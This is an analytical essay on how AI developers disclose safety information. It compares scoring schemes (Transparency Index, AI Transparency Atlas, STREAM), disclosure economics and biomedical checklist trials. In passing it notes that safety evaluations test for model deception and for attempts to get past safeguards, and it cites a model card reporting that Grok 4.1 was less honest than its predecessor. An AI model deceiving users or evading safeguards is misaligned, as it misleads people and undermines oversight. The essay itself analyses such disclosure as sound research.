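A company can also earn some points by explaining what information it lacks and why, for instance if it trained its model in someone else's data centre and cannot find out how much energy that took. This is reasonable because readers learn where the gap is, but a company could score 100 while the public still lacked some of the facts.

Two members of the team independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. This is good agreement, but less impressive than it looks, because two people awarding points at random at the average initial rate of about 31% would agree about 57% of the time. The team then sent companies their scores and let them respond, which raised the average by almost ten points. The process does not test whether companies' statements are true.

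### Weighted sections: the AI Transparency Atlas

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) weighted topics by importance. They drew the topics from existing model documentation, the European Union's AI Act and the Index, and grouped them into eight sections.

| Section | Weight |
|---|---|
| Model details, such as version and architecture | 15 |
| Inputs and outputs | 6 |
| Training data | 15 |
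| Hardware, software and energy use | 5 |
| Intended use | 10 |
| *Subtotal* | *51* |
| Critical risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks | 20 |
| Safety evaluation, such as tests for deception | 25 |
| Risk mitigations | 4 |
| *Subtotal* | *49* |

Mamirov and colleagues intended these weights to favour safety. Yet a developer that fully described its model's technical details, data and uses, but published nothing on risks, safety tests or mitigations, would earn 51 points out of 100 (15 + 6 + 15 + 5 + 10), two more than a developer that did the reverse. Three of those 51 points are for listing uses the developer advises against, which is arguably safety information, but the developer would still earn 48 without them. The weights within the sections are also odd, because everything a developer says about mitigations is worth four points in total, the same as a description of the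 model's architecture.

Real scores show the same weakness. The project's website, AI Transparency Atlas, gives Alibaba's Qwen3-Max model only 16% for safety evaluation. Yet combining its eight section scores using the weights gives 61 overall, because good marks for technical details and data make up for most of what is missing.

To score each item, a program searches the web for information about the model, and three language models label what it finds as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. The item gets the majority label. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3, whereas the Index took its team a year.

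Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that developers might chase points, but they argue that vague statements would earn less than detailed ones. The website describes a cruder rule, which gives a model full points for an item if the information is present and none if it is absent. One sentence saying that the developer tested whether users could trick the model into ignoring its safeguards could then earn the same four points as ten pages of results, so the score would measure little besides completeness.

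### Graded criteria: STREAM

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set a more detailed standard for a much narrower subject. STREAM covers only how developers report benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions or tasks, that test a model's abilities in chemistry and biology. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- why the test is relevant to a particular threat;
- how the testers built and graded it;
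- how hard they tried to bring out the model's full abilities;
- how the model performed;
- how human experts or other models compare;
- what the developer concluded.

A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and otherwise nothing. For example, the minimum for the safeguards criterion is that the developer says which safeguards were on during the test and whether the testers tried to get round them. For full credit, the developer must also describe how hard the testers tried, or explain why they did not try. This helps readers tell whether a model was unable to answer or refused to.

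McCaslin and colleagues tried to make it hard for developers to give empty answers. They replaced vague questions, such as whether the report describes how the test was developed, with concrete ones, such as whether it describes the question-writers' experience. They also wrote a model answer for each criterion. The last passing sentence in the table of dimensions above is adapted from a model answer in which the developer registered its threshold with an outside party before the test.

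STREAM also handles dangerous information better than the Index does. A developer can leave sensitive details out of its report without losing credit if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishes a statement from that body. This gives outsiders some assurance about the details they cannot see.

In the Index and the Atlas, a high mark on one topic can offset disclosing nothing on another. McCaslin and colleagues, by contrast, regard every STREAM criterion as necessary. In their view, a report that falls short on any of them gives outsiders too little information for independent scrutiny, whatever its total score. They also count only what is in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a comparison with human experts that appears in a separate paper.

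STREAM scores how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A report on a badly designed test can get full marks if it gives readers enough information to see that the design was bad.

Grading still takes judgement. When Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three company reports from spring 2025, two of the three graders usually graded each test independently, and all three then met to resolve disagreements, sometimes by majority vote. They also invited the companies to object. All three graders had helped to write STREAM, so their agreement does not show that other people would give the same grades.

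Grading each test separately reveals differences that a single score for the company would hide. In their results, OpenAI's o3 report at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one biology test but only 8 of 22 for another. None of the three reports included a sample question or a description of what results would have changed the developer's conclusions.

### Why xAI scored about 80% and 14 out of 100

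In December 2025, Mamirov and colleagues' Atlas put xAI's compliance at about 80%, among the best of any developer. The same month, Wan and colleagues' Index gave it 14 out of 100, tied for last with the image-generation company Midjourney, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Stricter marking cannot fully explain this gap, because it would lower every company's score without moving one from near the top to the bottom.

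One possible explanation is that Wan and colleagues scored Grok 3, xAI's flagship in May 2025, while the Atlas also covered newer models. xAI's documentation changed that year. In July, Fortune (2025) criticised the company for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. On August 20, xAI published the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which has a section on safeguards against requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber weapons.

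But the Atlas website also scores Grok 3. Grok 3's section scores work out at 75.5 out of 100, compared with 93.5 for Grok 4. The two schemes are therefore more than 60 points apart even for the same model.

| Scores for Grok 3 | Index | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 14 | 75.5 |
| Risks | 0% | 100% |
| Mitigations | 0% | 100% |
| Training data | 0% | 60% |

The choice of items explains part of this gap. At least 31 of the 86 points xAI lost on the Index were for what goes into a model, including energy use, costs and the organisation of its staff. The Atlas has few such items. The risk items also differ. The Atlas gives a developer credit for information on topics such as cyberattacks and child safety, while the Index requires steps such as publishing risk tests when the model is released, naming the outsiders who tested it, or releasing its code. A developer that wrote about every risk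 in the Atlas a month after release could earn full marks there and very little on the Index.

The two schemes can be compared more closely on training data, where they cover much the same facts. The Atlas has three items on it, worth 7, 6 and 2 points, and Grok 3 scored 60%, or 9 of the 15. The website scores each item all or nothing, so those 9 points must be the 7 and the 2, with the 7 awarded for "training dataset". Yet the Stanford team found no information on which public datasets xAI used, how large its data was, or what languages it contained, and awarded none of the 20 points for data.

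The team found a passage in xAI's privacy policy about using people's content to develop its services, but decided that it did not answer their questions. A more lenient scorer might have counted it, so the disagreement on this topic is probably about how much information is enough.

The choice of scorer may also matter. Wan and colleagues used an AI agent to search for information on six companies, including xAI. On average, the agent found more than the human team on 13 indicators per company and less on 8. But it also returned passages that only looked relevant, and often only an expert would notice. The Atlas uses a majority vote of three language models instead of an expert, and the vote offers little protection if the search gives all three the same misleading passage.

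xAI also declined to write its own report for the Index, so the Stanford team had to compile one from public information. Companies that wrote their own scored considerably higher. But Anthropic did not write one either, and it scored 60% on risks and 80% on mitigations, so this does not account for xAI's zeros.

The Index is the more credible of the two on Grok 3, because people checked the evidence and published their reasons. For judging safety disclosure, its 0% for risks is more informative than the total of 14, which depends partly on subjects like energy use. Both scores are out of date as a guide to xAI's practice, since the card it later published for Grok 4.6 has separate sections on cybersecurity, biology and resistance to users' attempts to trick the model.

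The disagreement matters for any study of standard forms. If model cards that follow a template scored higher on the Atlas, it might be because templates lead developers to mention more topics, even if they say nothing of substance about them. This is more likely because the Atlas's topics come partly from existing model cards. A study needs to measure the dimensions separately and check accuracy against something other than the card.

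### When a form predicts good disclosure without improving it

Even with a perfect measure of quality, simply comparing developers that use a form with those that do not could be badly misleading. An invented example of 100 model releases shows why. Developers with strong safety teams make 50 of the releases and use a standard template for 40 of them. Other developers make the other 50 and use the template for 10. With or without the template, developers with strong safety teams disclose well in 80% of their releases, and the other developers do so in 20%.

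| Developer | Good disclosure with the template | Good disclosure without it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong safety team | 32 of 40 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Others | 2 of 10 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| All | 34 of 50 (68%) | 16 of 50 (32%) |

Overall, disclosure is good in 68% of the releases that use the template and 32% of those that do not. The template predicts good disclosure, meaning that someone who knows only whether a developer used it can better guess the quality of the disclosure. But the template has no effect on that quality, and the 36-point gap exists because strong safety teams use the template more often.

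Whether this matters depends on the decision. A hospital choosing between two AI models could sensibly treat use of the template as a good sign. But a regulator would not improve disclosure by making the template compulsory. If all 100 releases used it, strong teams would disclose well in 40 and the others in 10, for the same total of 50 as before. The template would also stop being a good sign, since everyone would use it.

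The overall gap is a poor measure of how well a template works. If the template instead doubled the rate of good disclosure among the other developers, from 20% to 40%, they would disclose well in 4 of their 10 templated releases, and the overall rate for templated releases would rise only from 68% to 72%. Someone who saw only the totals would see little difference between this template and the useless one, but making this one compulsory would raise the number of good disclosures from 52 to 60.

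Bias could also make the template look harmful even if it helped, for example if regulators or customers demanded it mainly from developers with a poor record. What a developer has to disclose could also influence which form it chooses. A developer that has already run thorough safety tests may choose a detailed template because it has plenty to report, while one with little to report may prefer a blog post.

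In the invented example, comparing strong teams only with strong teams, and the others only with each other, shows that the template makes no difference within either group. Researchers can make the same comparison among real developers if they can measure the strength of each safety team, but this is difficult from outside. The number of safety staff or published papers is a rough measure at best, and any difference in strength it misses could still make the template appear to have an effect it doesn't have.

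Comparing each developer's releases before and after it adopts a template avoids some of this problem, because many of the differences between companies don't change over that time. But a company may adopt a template because it has just hired a new head of safety, who would have improved its disclosure anyway. The reports that Reed and colleagues graded came out before STREAM, so they could be the "before" in such a comparison. Including developers that never adopted STREAM would help separate its effect from changes across the industry.

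A randomised trial would give the clearest answer. Researchers would randomly assign each release to use either the template or the developer's usual format. This would spread strong safety teams and other unmeasured factors across both groups. The assignment should happen before safety tests begin, because a template could help by prompting a developer to run a test it would otherwise have skipped.

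An editor would put all the documents into the same layout so that the scorers could not tell which had used the template. Auditors with access to the test logs would check a sample of the claims. The researchers would also have to keep every release in the group it was assigned to by coin toss. If they moved developers that ignored the template into the other group, the template group could again have a larger share of careful developers.

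The main difficulty is that there are few leading developers. If the template raised the share of good disclosures from 50% to 70%, a simple trial would need about 93 releases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual level of statistical significance. If all 13 companies in the Index took part and each released four models a year, the trial would take about three and a half years.

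Researchers could get results sooner by randomising individual safety tests within each report, since one report may describe dozens. But staff who had filled in the template for one test would probably remember its questions when they wrote up another without it, which would make the template look less effective than it is.

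## The argument that a standard form makes disclosure more reliable, and the objections to each step

Nobody has yet published a trial that randomly assigns leading AI developers to different forms. The case for standard forms therefore rests on a chain of reasoning, with evidence from other fields for some of the links:

1. A named question draws out information that a developer would otherwise leave unsaid.
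2. A fixed field makes silence visible, because anyone can see that it is blank.
3. Readers take a blank as bad news, so developers fill it in.
4. Fixed meanings make the answers comparable between developers and specific enough to check.
5. Developers answer more truthfully when someone could check.

The first step could work even if nobody outside the company read the form, because a question can remind a developer of something it was willing to disclose but had forgotten. The other steps concern developers that would prefer not to disclose, and they all depend on outsiders reading the form.

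### Named questions and empty answers

Suppose a developer tests its model with the safeguards on and forgets to say so in its report. A form with a field for safeguards would have prevented the omission with almost no extra work.

A reluctant developer can fill in the same field without disclosing anything, by writing "not applicable" or a stock phrase such as "We applied appropriate safeguards throughout." Biologists did much the same with the required field that Quiñones and colleagues examined. Stock phrases are also getting easier to produce, now that language models can draft a whole model card.

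Better questions, such as STREAM's requests for concrete facts, can partly solve this. A form could also require a reason for each "not applicable". "Not applicable, because the model only identifies crop diseases in photographs" is a good answer to a question about biological weapons, and the maker of a general chatbot could not plausibly give it. But somebody has to read the reasons and reject the bad ones, so a form alone does more to prevent forgetfulness than evasion.

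### Risks that have no field

A standard form makes omissions easier to notice, because a blank field is more obvious than a missing paragraph in a 300-page report. But this only helps with risks that the form's designers thought of. The original model card has prompts about camera types and lighting conditions, but none about whether a model could help someone make weapons. A developer that discovered such a risk could omit it and still fill in every field. The card would look complete, so readers might even be less suspicious than if they had read a short blog post.

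Designers can add a general question at the end, as Gebru and colleagues did with "Any other comments?" in each group of datasheet questions. But if a developer leaves it blank, readers can't tell whether the developer had nothing to add or something to hide. Designers can also revise the form. The team behind data statements did this, but needed about two years to see how people used the first version, and AI companies release new models every few months. For new risks, a form probably works best alongside free prose and outside testing.

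### Why silence should count against a developer

The idea that readers punish silence comes from economics. In 1981 two economists published proofs that a seller who can stay silent but cannot lie will usually tell buyers everything. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses boxes of apples to explain why. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples. If the label reads "at least six", buyers can infer that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same logic, a box with no label must be empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number. Economists call this unravelling.

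In theory, it works the same way for AI developers. Suppose four developers score 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100 for safety. Readers know the four scores, but not which developer has which. Each developer knows its own score and can publish proof of it or say nothing. It then wins contracts worth $1 million for each point in readers' estimate of its score.

If all four stay silent, readers estimate 50 for each of them, which is the average. The developers at 60 and 80 would gain by publishing, so they do. Readers then know that the silent developers are at 20 and 40, and estimate 30 for each. Now the developer at 40 gains by publishing too. Only the worst developer is left, and it has no reason to publish, because readers already know it is at 20.

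Now suppose that publishing costs 15 million dollars. A developer publishes only if its quality minus 15 is higher than readers' estimate of a silent developer. The developer at 80 publishes first, since it keeps 65 instead of 50. The developer at 60 stays silent at first, because it would keep only 45. But once the developer at 80 has published, the average of the silent group falls to 40, so the developer at 60 publishes too. That leaves an average of 30. The developer at 40 would keep only 25 if it published, so it stays silent, as does the developer at 20.

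If readers cannot verify claims, all four developers claim to be at 80, so readers learn nothing and go back to estimating 50 for each. Grossman similarly argues that goods must all sell at one price when buyers have no way to learn their quality.

| Developer's quality | Verifiable, free to publish | Verifiable, costs 15 to publish | Not verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Publishes, earns 80 | Publishes, keeps 65 | Claims 80, earns 50 |
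| 60 | Publishes, earns 60 | Publishes, keeps 45 | Claims 80, earns 50 |
| 40 | Publishes, earns 40 | Silent, earns 30 | Claims 80, earns 50 |
| 20 | Silent, earns 20 | Silent, earns 30 | Claims 80, earns 50 |

The middle case has a second stable outcome. If readers had assumed from the start that any silent developer was at 20, the developer at 40 would have published and kept 25 rather than accept 20. A form that made readers more suspicious of blanks could therefore lead that developer to publish even if the cost of publishing stayed the same. Alternatively, if a ready-made template brought the cost below 10, the developer at 40 would publish even if readers estimated 30 for silent developers.

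The other economist, Paul Milgrom, considered a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but may not misreport them (*Good News and Bad News*, 1981). The salesman too will disclose everything that matters to the buyer, but Milgrom's result depends on the strong assumption that buyers can verify each piece of data and also the statement "I have reported everything I know." They can rarely do that when the disclosure is in ordinary prose. The theory's best support for standard forms is that a fixed list of fields brings buyers closer to being able to verify this, because they can see which items on the list are missing.

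Milgrom also looked at buyers who can take in only some of the data, and found that the salesman will then report the most favourable pieces. Say a developer scores 90, 85, 80, 40 and 30 on five equally important safety tests, and its readers have time for only three results. The developer will report the three highest. Careful readers will conclude that the other two scores are no higher than 80, but cannot tell how far below 80 they are. A form that named the three tests in advance would take this choice away from the developer.

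### What disclosure can cost an AI developer

For a real developer, the cost of 15 could stand for staff time, legal risk or the effect of disclosure on competitors. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models the last of these. A laboratory that finds a dangerous capability in its model can publish proof so that others can protect themselves, for instance by fixing vulnerable software. But a rival may take the warning as a sign that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. Laboratories with a valuable lead have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often.

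Ding's real-world example is Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding adds that no one can tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule, so the example illustrates Ding's model but does not test it.

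The model also suggests that rewarding disclosure can make a rival speed up after a larger share of warnings. In an invented example that fits Ding's formulas, 60% of the laboratories that find a danger are well ahead, and a rival speeds up only if it thinks a warning is at least 50% likely to have come from one of these. At first, 15% of the leading laboratories and 22.5% of the others issue warnings, and the rival speeds up after half of the warnings. A subsidy that makes a warning worth 50% more to the laboratory raises those shares to 22.5% and about 34%, but the rival then speeds up after three-quarters of the warnings.

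Silence is also harder to interpret in this model than in the example of the four developers. A silent laboratory may have found a danger and be protecting its lead, or it may have found no danger. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* makes a similar point about a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive. If the seller knows the product is bad, he can stay silent and let buyers think the tests were inconclusive.

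Suppose that publishing is free but each of the four developers has a one-in-five chance of getting inconclusive results, in which case it can only stay silent. The developer at 20 also stays silent if its results are clear. Half of all silence then comes from inconclusive tests, where the average quality is 50, and half from a developer that knows it is at 20. Readers therefore estimate a silent developer's quality at 35, and the worst developer gains 15 million dollars by being rated at 35 instead of 20.

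A form could have separate entries for "not tested", "inconclusive" and "tested, result withheld". A developer with bad results could then no longer leave it unclear whether it had tested, and would have to admit to withholding the results or write something false. This would improve disclosure if false entries might be exposed. Otherwise the developer would write "inconclusive".

### Whether readers do distrust silence

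The theory assumes that readers think carefully about blanks. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. A computer gave one player, the sender, a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could reveal the number or stay silent, but could not lie. Another player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. A sender lost 29 points for a guess of 1 and earned 17 for a guess of 2, 57 for 3, 90 for 4 and 110 for 5.

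Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. If unravelling had worked, every sender with a 2 or more would have revealed it, and receivers would have guessed 1 whenever a sender stayed silent. Instead, many receivers guessed too high when a sender stayed silent, unless they had repeated feedback on how their guesses had turned out. Senders predicted receivers' guesses accurately on average, and those who expected higher guesses were more likely to stay silent. A sender with a 2 earned 17 points by revealing it, but 57 by staying silent if the receiver then guessed 3.

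Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, used the same numbers and a similar game to test whether two features of real life would make receivers warier. In one version, pairs of receivers had a minute to discuss each case in an online chat before guessing. In another, the sender became a restaurant owner who could display or hide a food hygiene rating. Neither change significantly affected the guesses. Montero and Sheth also found that senders with middling numbers stayed silent too often, since even the limited suspicion receivers showed made it worthwhile to reveal more.

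Similar behaviour occurs in real markets. Sah and Read's *Mind The (Information) Gap* describes Alan Mathios's study of salad dressings sold before makers had to state the fat content. Nearly all low-fat dressings stated it, compared with 60% of those with intermediate amounts and 20% of those with the most. Under full unravelling, only the fattiest would have left it out.

All this evidence applies to AI only by analogy. Regulators and corporate buyers may read a model card more critically than shoppers read a salad dressing label. But they rarely get the feedback that made receivers in the laboratory warier, because they seldom find out what a developer left off its card.

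The pressure to publish can work even if some readers are not suspicious. In the example of the four developers, with publishing free again, some trusting readers might infer nothing from silence and estimate 50, while the rest assume the worst and estimate 20. If the contracts depend on the average estimate, the developer at 40 will publish unless more than two-thirds of readers are trusting, but the developer at 20 will stay silent as long as any readers are trusting.

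The layout of the information also matters. In six experiments with consumers, Sah and Read found that people often failed to notice that a seller had deliberately withheld something, or were charitable about it when they did. People assumed the worst only when the gap was very obvious and they could compare several profiles side by side. Sah and Read also mention an experiment by Leslie John and colleagues in which people did assume the worst of anyone who picked "choose not to answer" when asked about sensitive matters, such as cheating on taxes.

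These findings favour forms that make developers' answers easy to compare. A blank on a single model card may do little, but a blank beside five competitors' answers in a table should be much more effective. Fixed fields make such a table easier to compile, and a few attentive people can then spot most omissions on behalf of other readers. xAI published its model card for Grok 4 a month after Fortune criticised the lack of a safety report, which fits the idea that a few people's scrutiny can prompt disclosure, though xAI may have been planning to publish the card anyway. A law could also penalise blanks that readers would overlook.

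The theory is weakest when readers pay no attention at all. Milgrom noted that his model allows an outcome in which the buyer ignores the salesman's reports and the salesman reports nothing useful. He dismissed this outcome as unreasonable because a buyer would not really ignore precise information. But readers might well ignore precise information in a system card of several hundred pages.

### Answers that no outsider can check

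Fixed meanings make claims easier to compare. Two developers may both report that their models refuse 95% of dangerous requests, even though one tested with blunt requests and the other with disguised ones. If a form specifies the set of requests, the two figures measure the same thing. Fixed meanings also helped Toker and colleagues find mislabelled tissue samples, because "male" and "female" are definite enough to check against gene activity.

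A good form turns claims that are hard to verify into claims that are easy to verify. In Grossman's examples, a seller can guarantee a diamond's weight because it is easy to verify, but a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world" is hard to verify, mainly because nobody has said what "best" means.

But outsiders cannot check many claims about AI safety without the developer's cooperation, even when the claims are precise. One example is "Without safeguards, the model answered 94 of 200 questions about pathogens." For such claims, the developer is in the position shown in the last column of the table of four developers, where every developer can claim 80.

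A precise claim is still more useful than a vague one, because someone may be able to check it later. If an employee leaked the test logs, or the developer gave a government institute access to the model, the logs or the institute's tests could show that "94 of 200" was false. Any customer can immediately check some claims about the released model, such as its refusal rate on a public set of requests.

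Grossman also describes a way round the problem. Buyers cannot easily judge how well a car was built, but they can see whether it breaks down, so the manufacturer can offer a warranty against breakdowns. An AI developer could similarly promise to pay anyone who gets past its safeguards. Readers could learn something about the safeguards from that promise that they could not learn from a form. The promise would not help with rare disasters, because readers need to know whether the developer was telling the truth before one happens.

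### Forms that become targets

The last step of the argument is that developers tell the truth when someone could check their claims. But their honesty depends on how likely a check is. Suppose a false claim brings a developer $20 million but costs it $100 million if exposed. Lying is then profitable on average as long as the chance of exposure is below one in five. A form makes exposure possible by making the claim specific, but it does not raise the chance much if nobody checks.

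Even with frequent checks, developers can satisfy a form in ways its designers did not intend. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less informative once people have a reason to aim at it. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed the problem in monetary policy in the 1970s.

An invented example shows how this could happen to completeness. A form has one field for each of 20 safety tests. Four developers have run 5, 10, 15 and 20 of the tests, and each fills in only the fields for the tests it ran. Their completeness scores are 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, which correctly ranks them by how much they tested. Then a newspaper starts publishing the scores. The first three developers write "Assessed, no significant concerns" in their remaining fields, and all four score 100%. Readers can no longer tell from the scores who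 tested more, although nobody has run fewer tests.

In this example the developers wrote something false, and an auditor could catch them. They could also have written only true statements by running the easiest available version of each missing test. An outsider would then have to judge whether the tests were any good, because checking for false statements would not reveal the problem.

The whole argument assumes that readers care about blank fields, since developers otherwise have little reason to fill them in. But the more readers care, the more a developer gains by gaming the form with answers that take little effort to write.

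Designers can make low-effort answers less rewarding by giving credit for the content of an answer instead of its presence, as Wan and colleagues did when they made the rules of their transparency index stricter. An auditor could also pick a few fields at random after the developer has submitted the form and ask for the evidence behind them. The developer then cannot tell in advance which answers it can safely neglect. However, these checks require access to the developer's records, which a form cannot provide.

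### The rival argument: forms as ritual

A more sceptical view is that forms mostly make disclosure look complete. Its main source is *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* by Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics. Power set out to explain why auditing had spread so quickly in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, moving beyond companies' accounts to hospitals, teaching, technology and the environment.

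Power traces this growth to political demands for accountability and argues that people expect more from audits than audits can deliver. An auditor cannot easily judge whether a university teaches well, but can much more easily check that it has a procedure for monitoring its teaching and has kept the right records. Organisations therefore produce procedures and records that an auditor can inspect, and the public feels reassured.

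A standard form may fail to change the work itself, or may change it for the worse. An organisation may keep its paperwork separate from what it does, so that only the number of documents changes. In an AI company, this would mean that a documentation team fills in the safety form after the decision to release the model. Alternatively, staff may shift their effort towards whatever the auditors can check, at the expense of things that matter more. Safety researchers would then spend their time on the tests that the form lists and neglect a new danger that it does not.

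Power was not writing about AI, so his argument applies to it by analogy, as the theory of disclosure does. The two differ most in what they assume about readers. Grossman and Milgrom assume suspicious readers who look for what is missing, whereas in Power's account people want reassurance and accept a completed procedure as a substitute for knowing whether the work is good. The laboratory results are closer to Power on this point, but they concern missing answers, and no participant was shown a long form full of answers that said little.

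His critique also weakens the most obvious remedy for bad forms, which is outside verification. An auditor adds information by rerunning a developer's test, but only adds paperwork by confirming that the developer "has a process for assessing biological risks". The critique is therefore more damaging to forms that describe processes than to forms that report results.

A critic determined to see standard forms as a ritual can explain almost any evidence that way, treating a short form as a token gesture and a long one as an elaborate show. This is a weakness in the argument, which is useful only if it predicts something that would not happen if forms worked.

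### Observations that would favour each argument

Several observations would help to separate the two arguments, if researchers made them both before and after developers adopted a form.

| What to look at | If forms improve disclosure | If forms produce only the look of completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Newly filled fields | Specific facts that the developer had not published before, some of them unfavourable | Stock phrases, "not applicable" and facts already available elsewhere |
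| Wording from one model to the next | Changes when the model or the tests change | Stays the same even when the model changes a good deal |
| Claims checked against test logs | Fewer are false or misleading | As many are false or misleading |
| Conduct before release | Developers run tests they would have skipped, and sometimes delay a release | Developers run the same tests and write more about them |
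| Risks without a field | Developers report them as often as before, or more | Developers report them less often |
| Readers' judgements | Readers predict the model's behaviour better | Readers trust the developer more but predict no better |
| After someone publishes rankings | Scores rise along with the results of outside checks | Scores rise and the results of outside checks do not |

The table leaves out increases in completeness and uniformity because both arguments predict them. Developers who use the same form will produce similar documents even if they disclose very little. Completeness and uniformity are also the easiest things to measure, but a study that measures only these cannot help to decide between the arguments.

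Unfavourable facts are harder to explain as ritual, because a developer that only wanted to look thorough could have left them out. For example, xAI's card for Grok 4.1 includes figures showing that the model was less honest than its predecessor. But to credit the form for this disclosure, a researcher would need some reason to think that xAI would have omitted those figures from an ordinary blog post.

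## What trials of reporting checklists in biomedical journals found

Biomedical journals have tested standard forms more rigorously than anyone else. Many ask authors for a reporting checklist, which lists facts a paper should contain, such as how the researchers decided which animals got a treatment. A large journal receives thousands of manuscripts a year, so it can request the checklist for a random half of them and see whether those papers turn out better. There are too few leading AI developers for anyone to run such a trial quickly with model cards.

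These checklists also resemble safety disclosure more than a record of a tissue sample does, because many of their items concern precautions against misleading results. Scientists who skipped a precaution have a reason not to disclose it, as does an AI developer that tested its model carelessly. The evidence still applies to AI only by analogy.

Four items come up repeatedly in this research:

- randomisation: chance decides which animals or patients get the treatment, so that researchers cannot give it to the healthiest ones;
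- blinding: the people who measure the results do not know who got the treatment;
- sample size calculation: the researchers work out beforehand how many animals or patients they need;
- exclusions: the researchers say which animals or patients they left out of the analysis.

### A request that nobody enforced

The ARRIVE guidelines (Animal Research: Reporting of In Vivo Experiments), published in 2010, set out what a paper on animal experiments should report. Many journals endorsed them, but papers did not improve much. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested whether asking authors for a completed checklist would help.

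The trial used 1,689 manuscripts submitted to PLOS ONE, a very large scientific journal, between March and June 2015. A computer assigned 845 to the checklist group and 844 to normal handling. Staff told authors in the checklist group that their manuscript could not advance until they sent a completed ARRIVE checklist showing the page where they had addressed each item. In practice, staff asked twice and then let the manuscript through. They never compared a checklist with its manuscript. The authors, academic editors and peer reviewers did not know that a trial was under way.

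PLOS ONE accepted 672 of the manuscripts, 340 with normal handling and 332 from the checklist group. (The abstract says 762, apparently a slip, since the two groups add up to 672.) Trained reviewers scored the papers on 38 items without knowing which group each came from. No paper in either group complied fully. The median paper covered 36.8% of the relevant items with normal handling and 39.5% with the checklist. The only item that improved significantly was the description of animal husbandry, such as lighting, temperature and food, which rose from 52.1% of papers to 74.1%.

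Husbandry is probably among the easiest items to add, because a laboratory already knows what it feeds its mice and mentioning it doesn't make a study look worse. Blinding can be more awkward to discuss, and the share of papers that addressed it barely changed, from 18.8% to 19.2%.

Still, the checklist may have had small effects that the trial could not detect. Of the 38 items, 29 were at least slightly more common in the checklist group, mostly by a few percentage points. Hair and colleagues had designed the trial to detect larger increases, such as from 30% to 50%. Statements about randomisation rose from 29.1% to 41.5%, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance and did not test it for significance. They concluded that only a much larger benefit would justify the extra work. The request also delayed manuscripts in the checklist group, which spent a median of nine days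 in the editorial office instead of six.

Authors returned the checklist for 301 of the 332 papers in the checklist group, yet most of those 301 papers lacked more than half of what it covered. Leaving out the other 31 papers made little difference, so failure to return the checklist cannot explain the poor result.

### What authors claim on their checklists

Nobody compared the PLOS ONE checklists with the papers, so the trial cannot show whether authors left entries blank or gave page numbers for facts that were not there. In *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported?*, Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018) made that comparison for CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a checklist for reports of randomised medical trials. CONSORT first appeared in 1996, and the 2010 version has 25 items and a diagram of how many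 patients remained at each stage.

Blanco and colleagues picked 12 trials at random from three journals that publish authors' checklists alongside the papers. Six of the trials needed a special version of CONSORT, for example because the researchers had randomised groups of people instead of individuals, but none of those six teams had used it. Among the other six, only one checklist fully matched its paper on the six items that Blanco's team examined.

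One team, for instance, claimed to have explained how it stopped anyone from knowing or influencing which sequence of tests a participant would get. In its paper, the team said only that someone had blindly picked a card for each participant, which does not show that the team then followed the assignment on it.

Twelve papers is a very small sample, and some mismatches were minor, such as a fact that appeared in a different part of the paper. Blanco and colleagues think some authors misunderstood what CONSORT required. They also suspect that the mere presence of a completed checklist falsely reassures editors and reviewers, as Michael Power's critique of auditing would predict.

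Claims to have followed ARRIVE are no more reliable. Kousholt, Præstegaard and colleagues (2023), in *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies*, examined 250 animal studies from 2018 with at least one author at a Danish university. Eighteen included a claim of compliance with ARRIVE, but none came close to complying. Only three came with a checklist, and the researchers found that these did not match the papers either. Important facts, such as the animals' health, were missing or marked "not relevant", much like the "not applicable" entries in BioSample.

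### Trials in which someone checked the papers

Blanco, Schroter and colleagues next tested a remedy in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (2020), using 24 reports of medical trials submitted to the journal BMJ Open, all with a completed CONSORT checklist. For a random half of them, Blanco, then a PhD student who specialised in reporting guidelines, used the checklist to find what the authors had written on eight important items. Blanco then wrote requests for exactly what was missing, which the journal sent to the authors with the ordinary peer reviews. If they had called their trial "double-blind", for example, they had to say who did not know which treatment the patients were getting.

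After revision, the papers that Blanco had checked reported an average of 7.0 of the eight items adequately, compared with 5.7 for the others. The same form had been filled in for both groups, so it cannot explain the difference.

The trial was small, and its headline figures include some invented scores. The journal rejected six of the 24 papers before revision. Blanco and colleagues gave each of these eight points minus its original score, reasoning that rejecting a badly reported paper is a success, so a paper that started with two points counted as a six. But among the 18 papers that authors revised, the gap was slightly larger, at 7.5 to 5.9.

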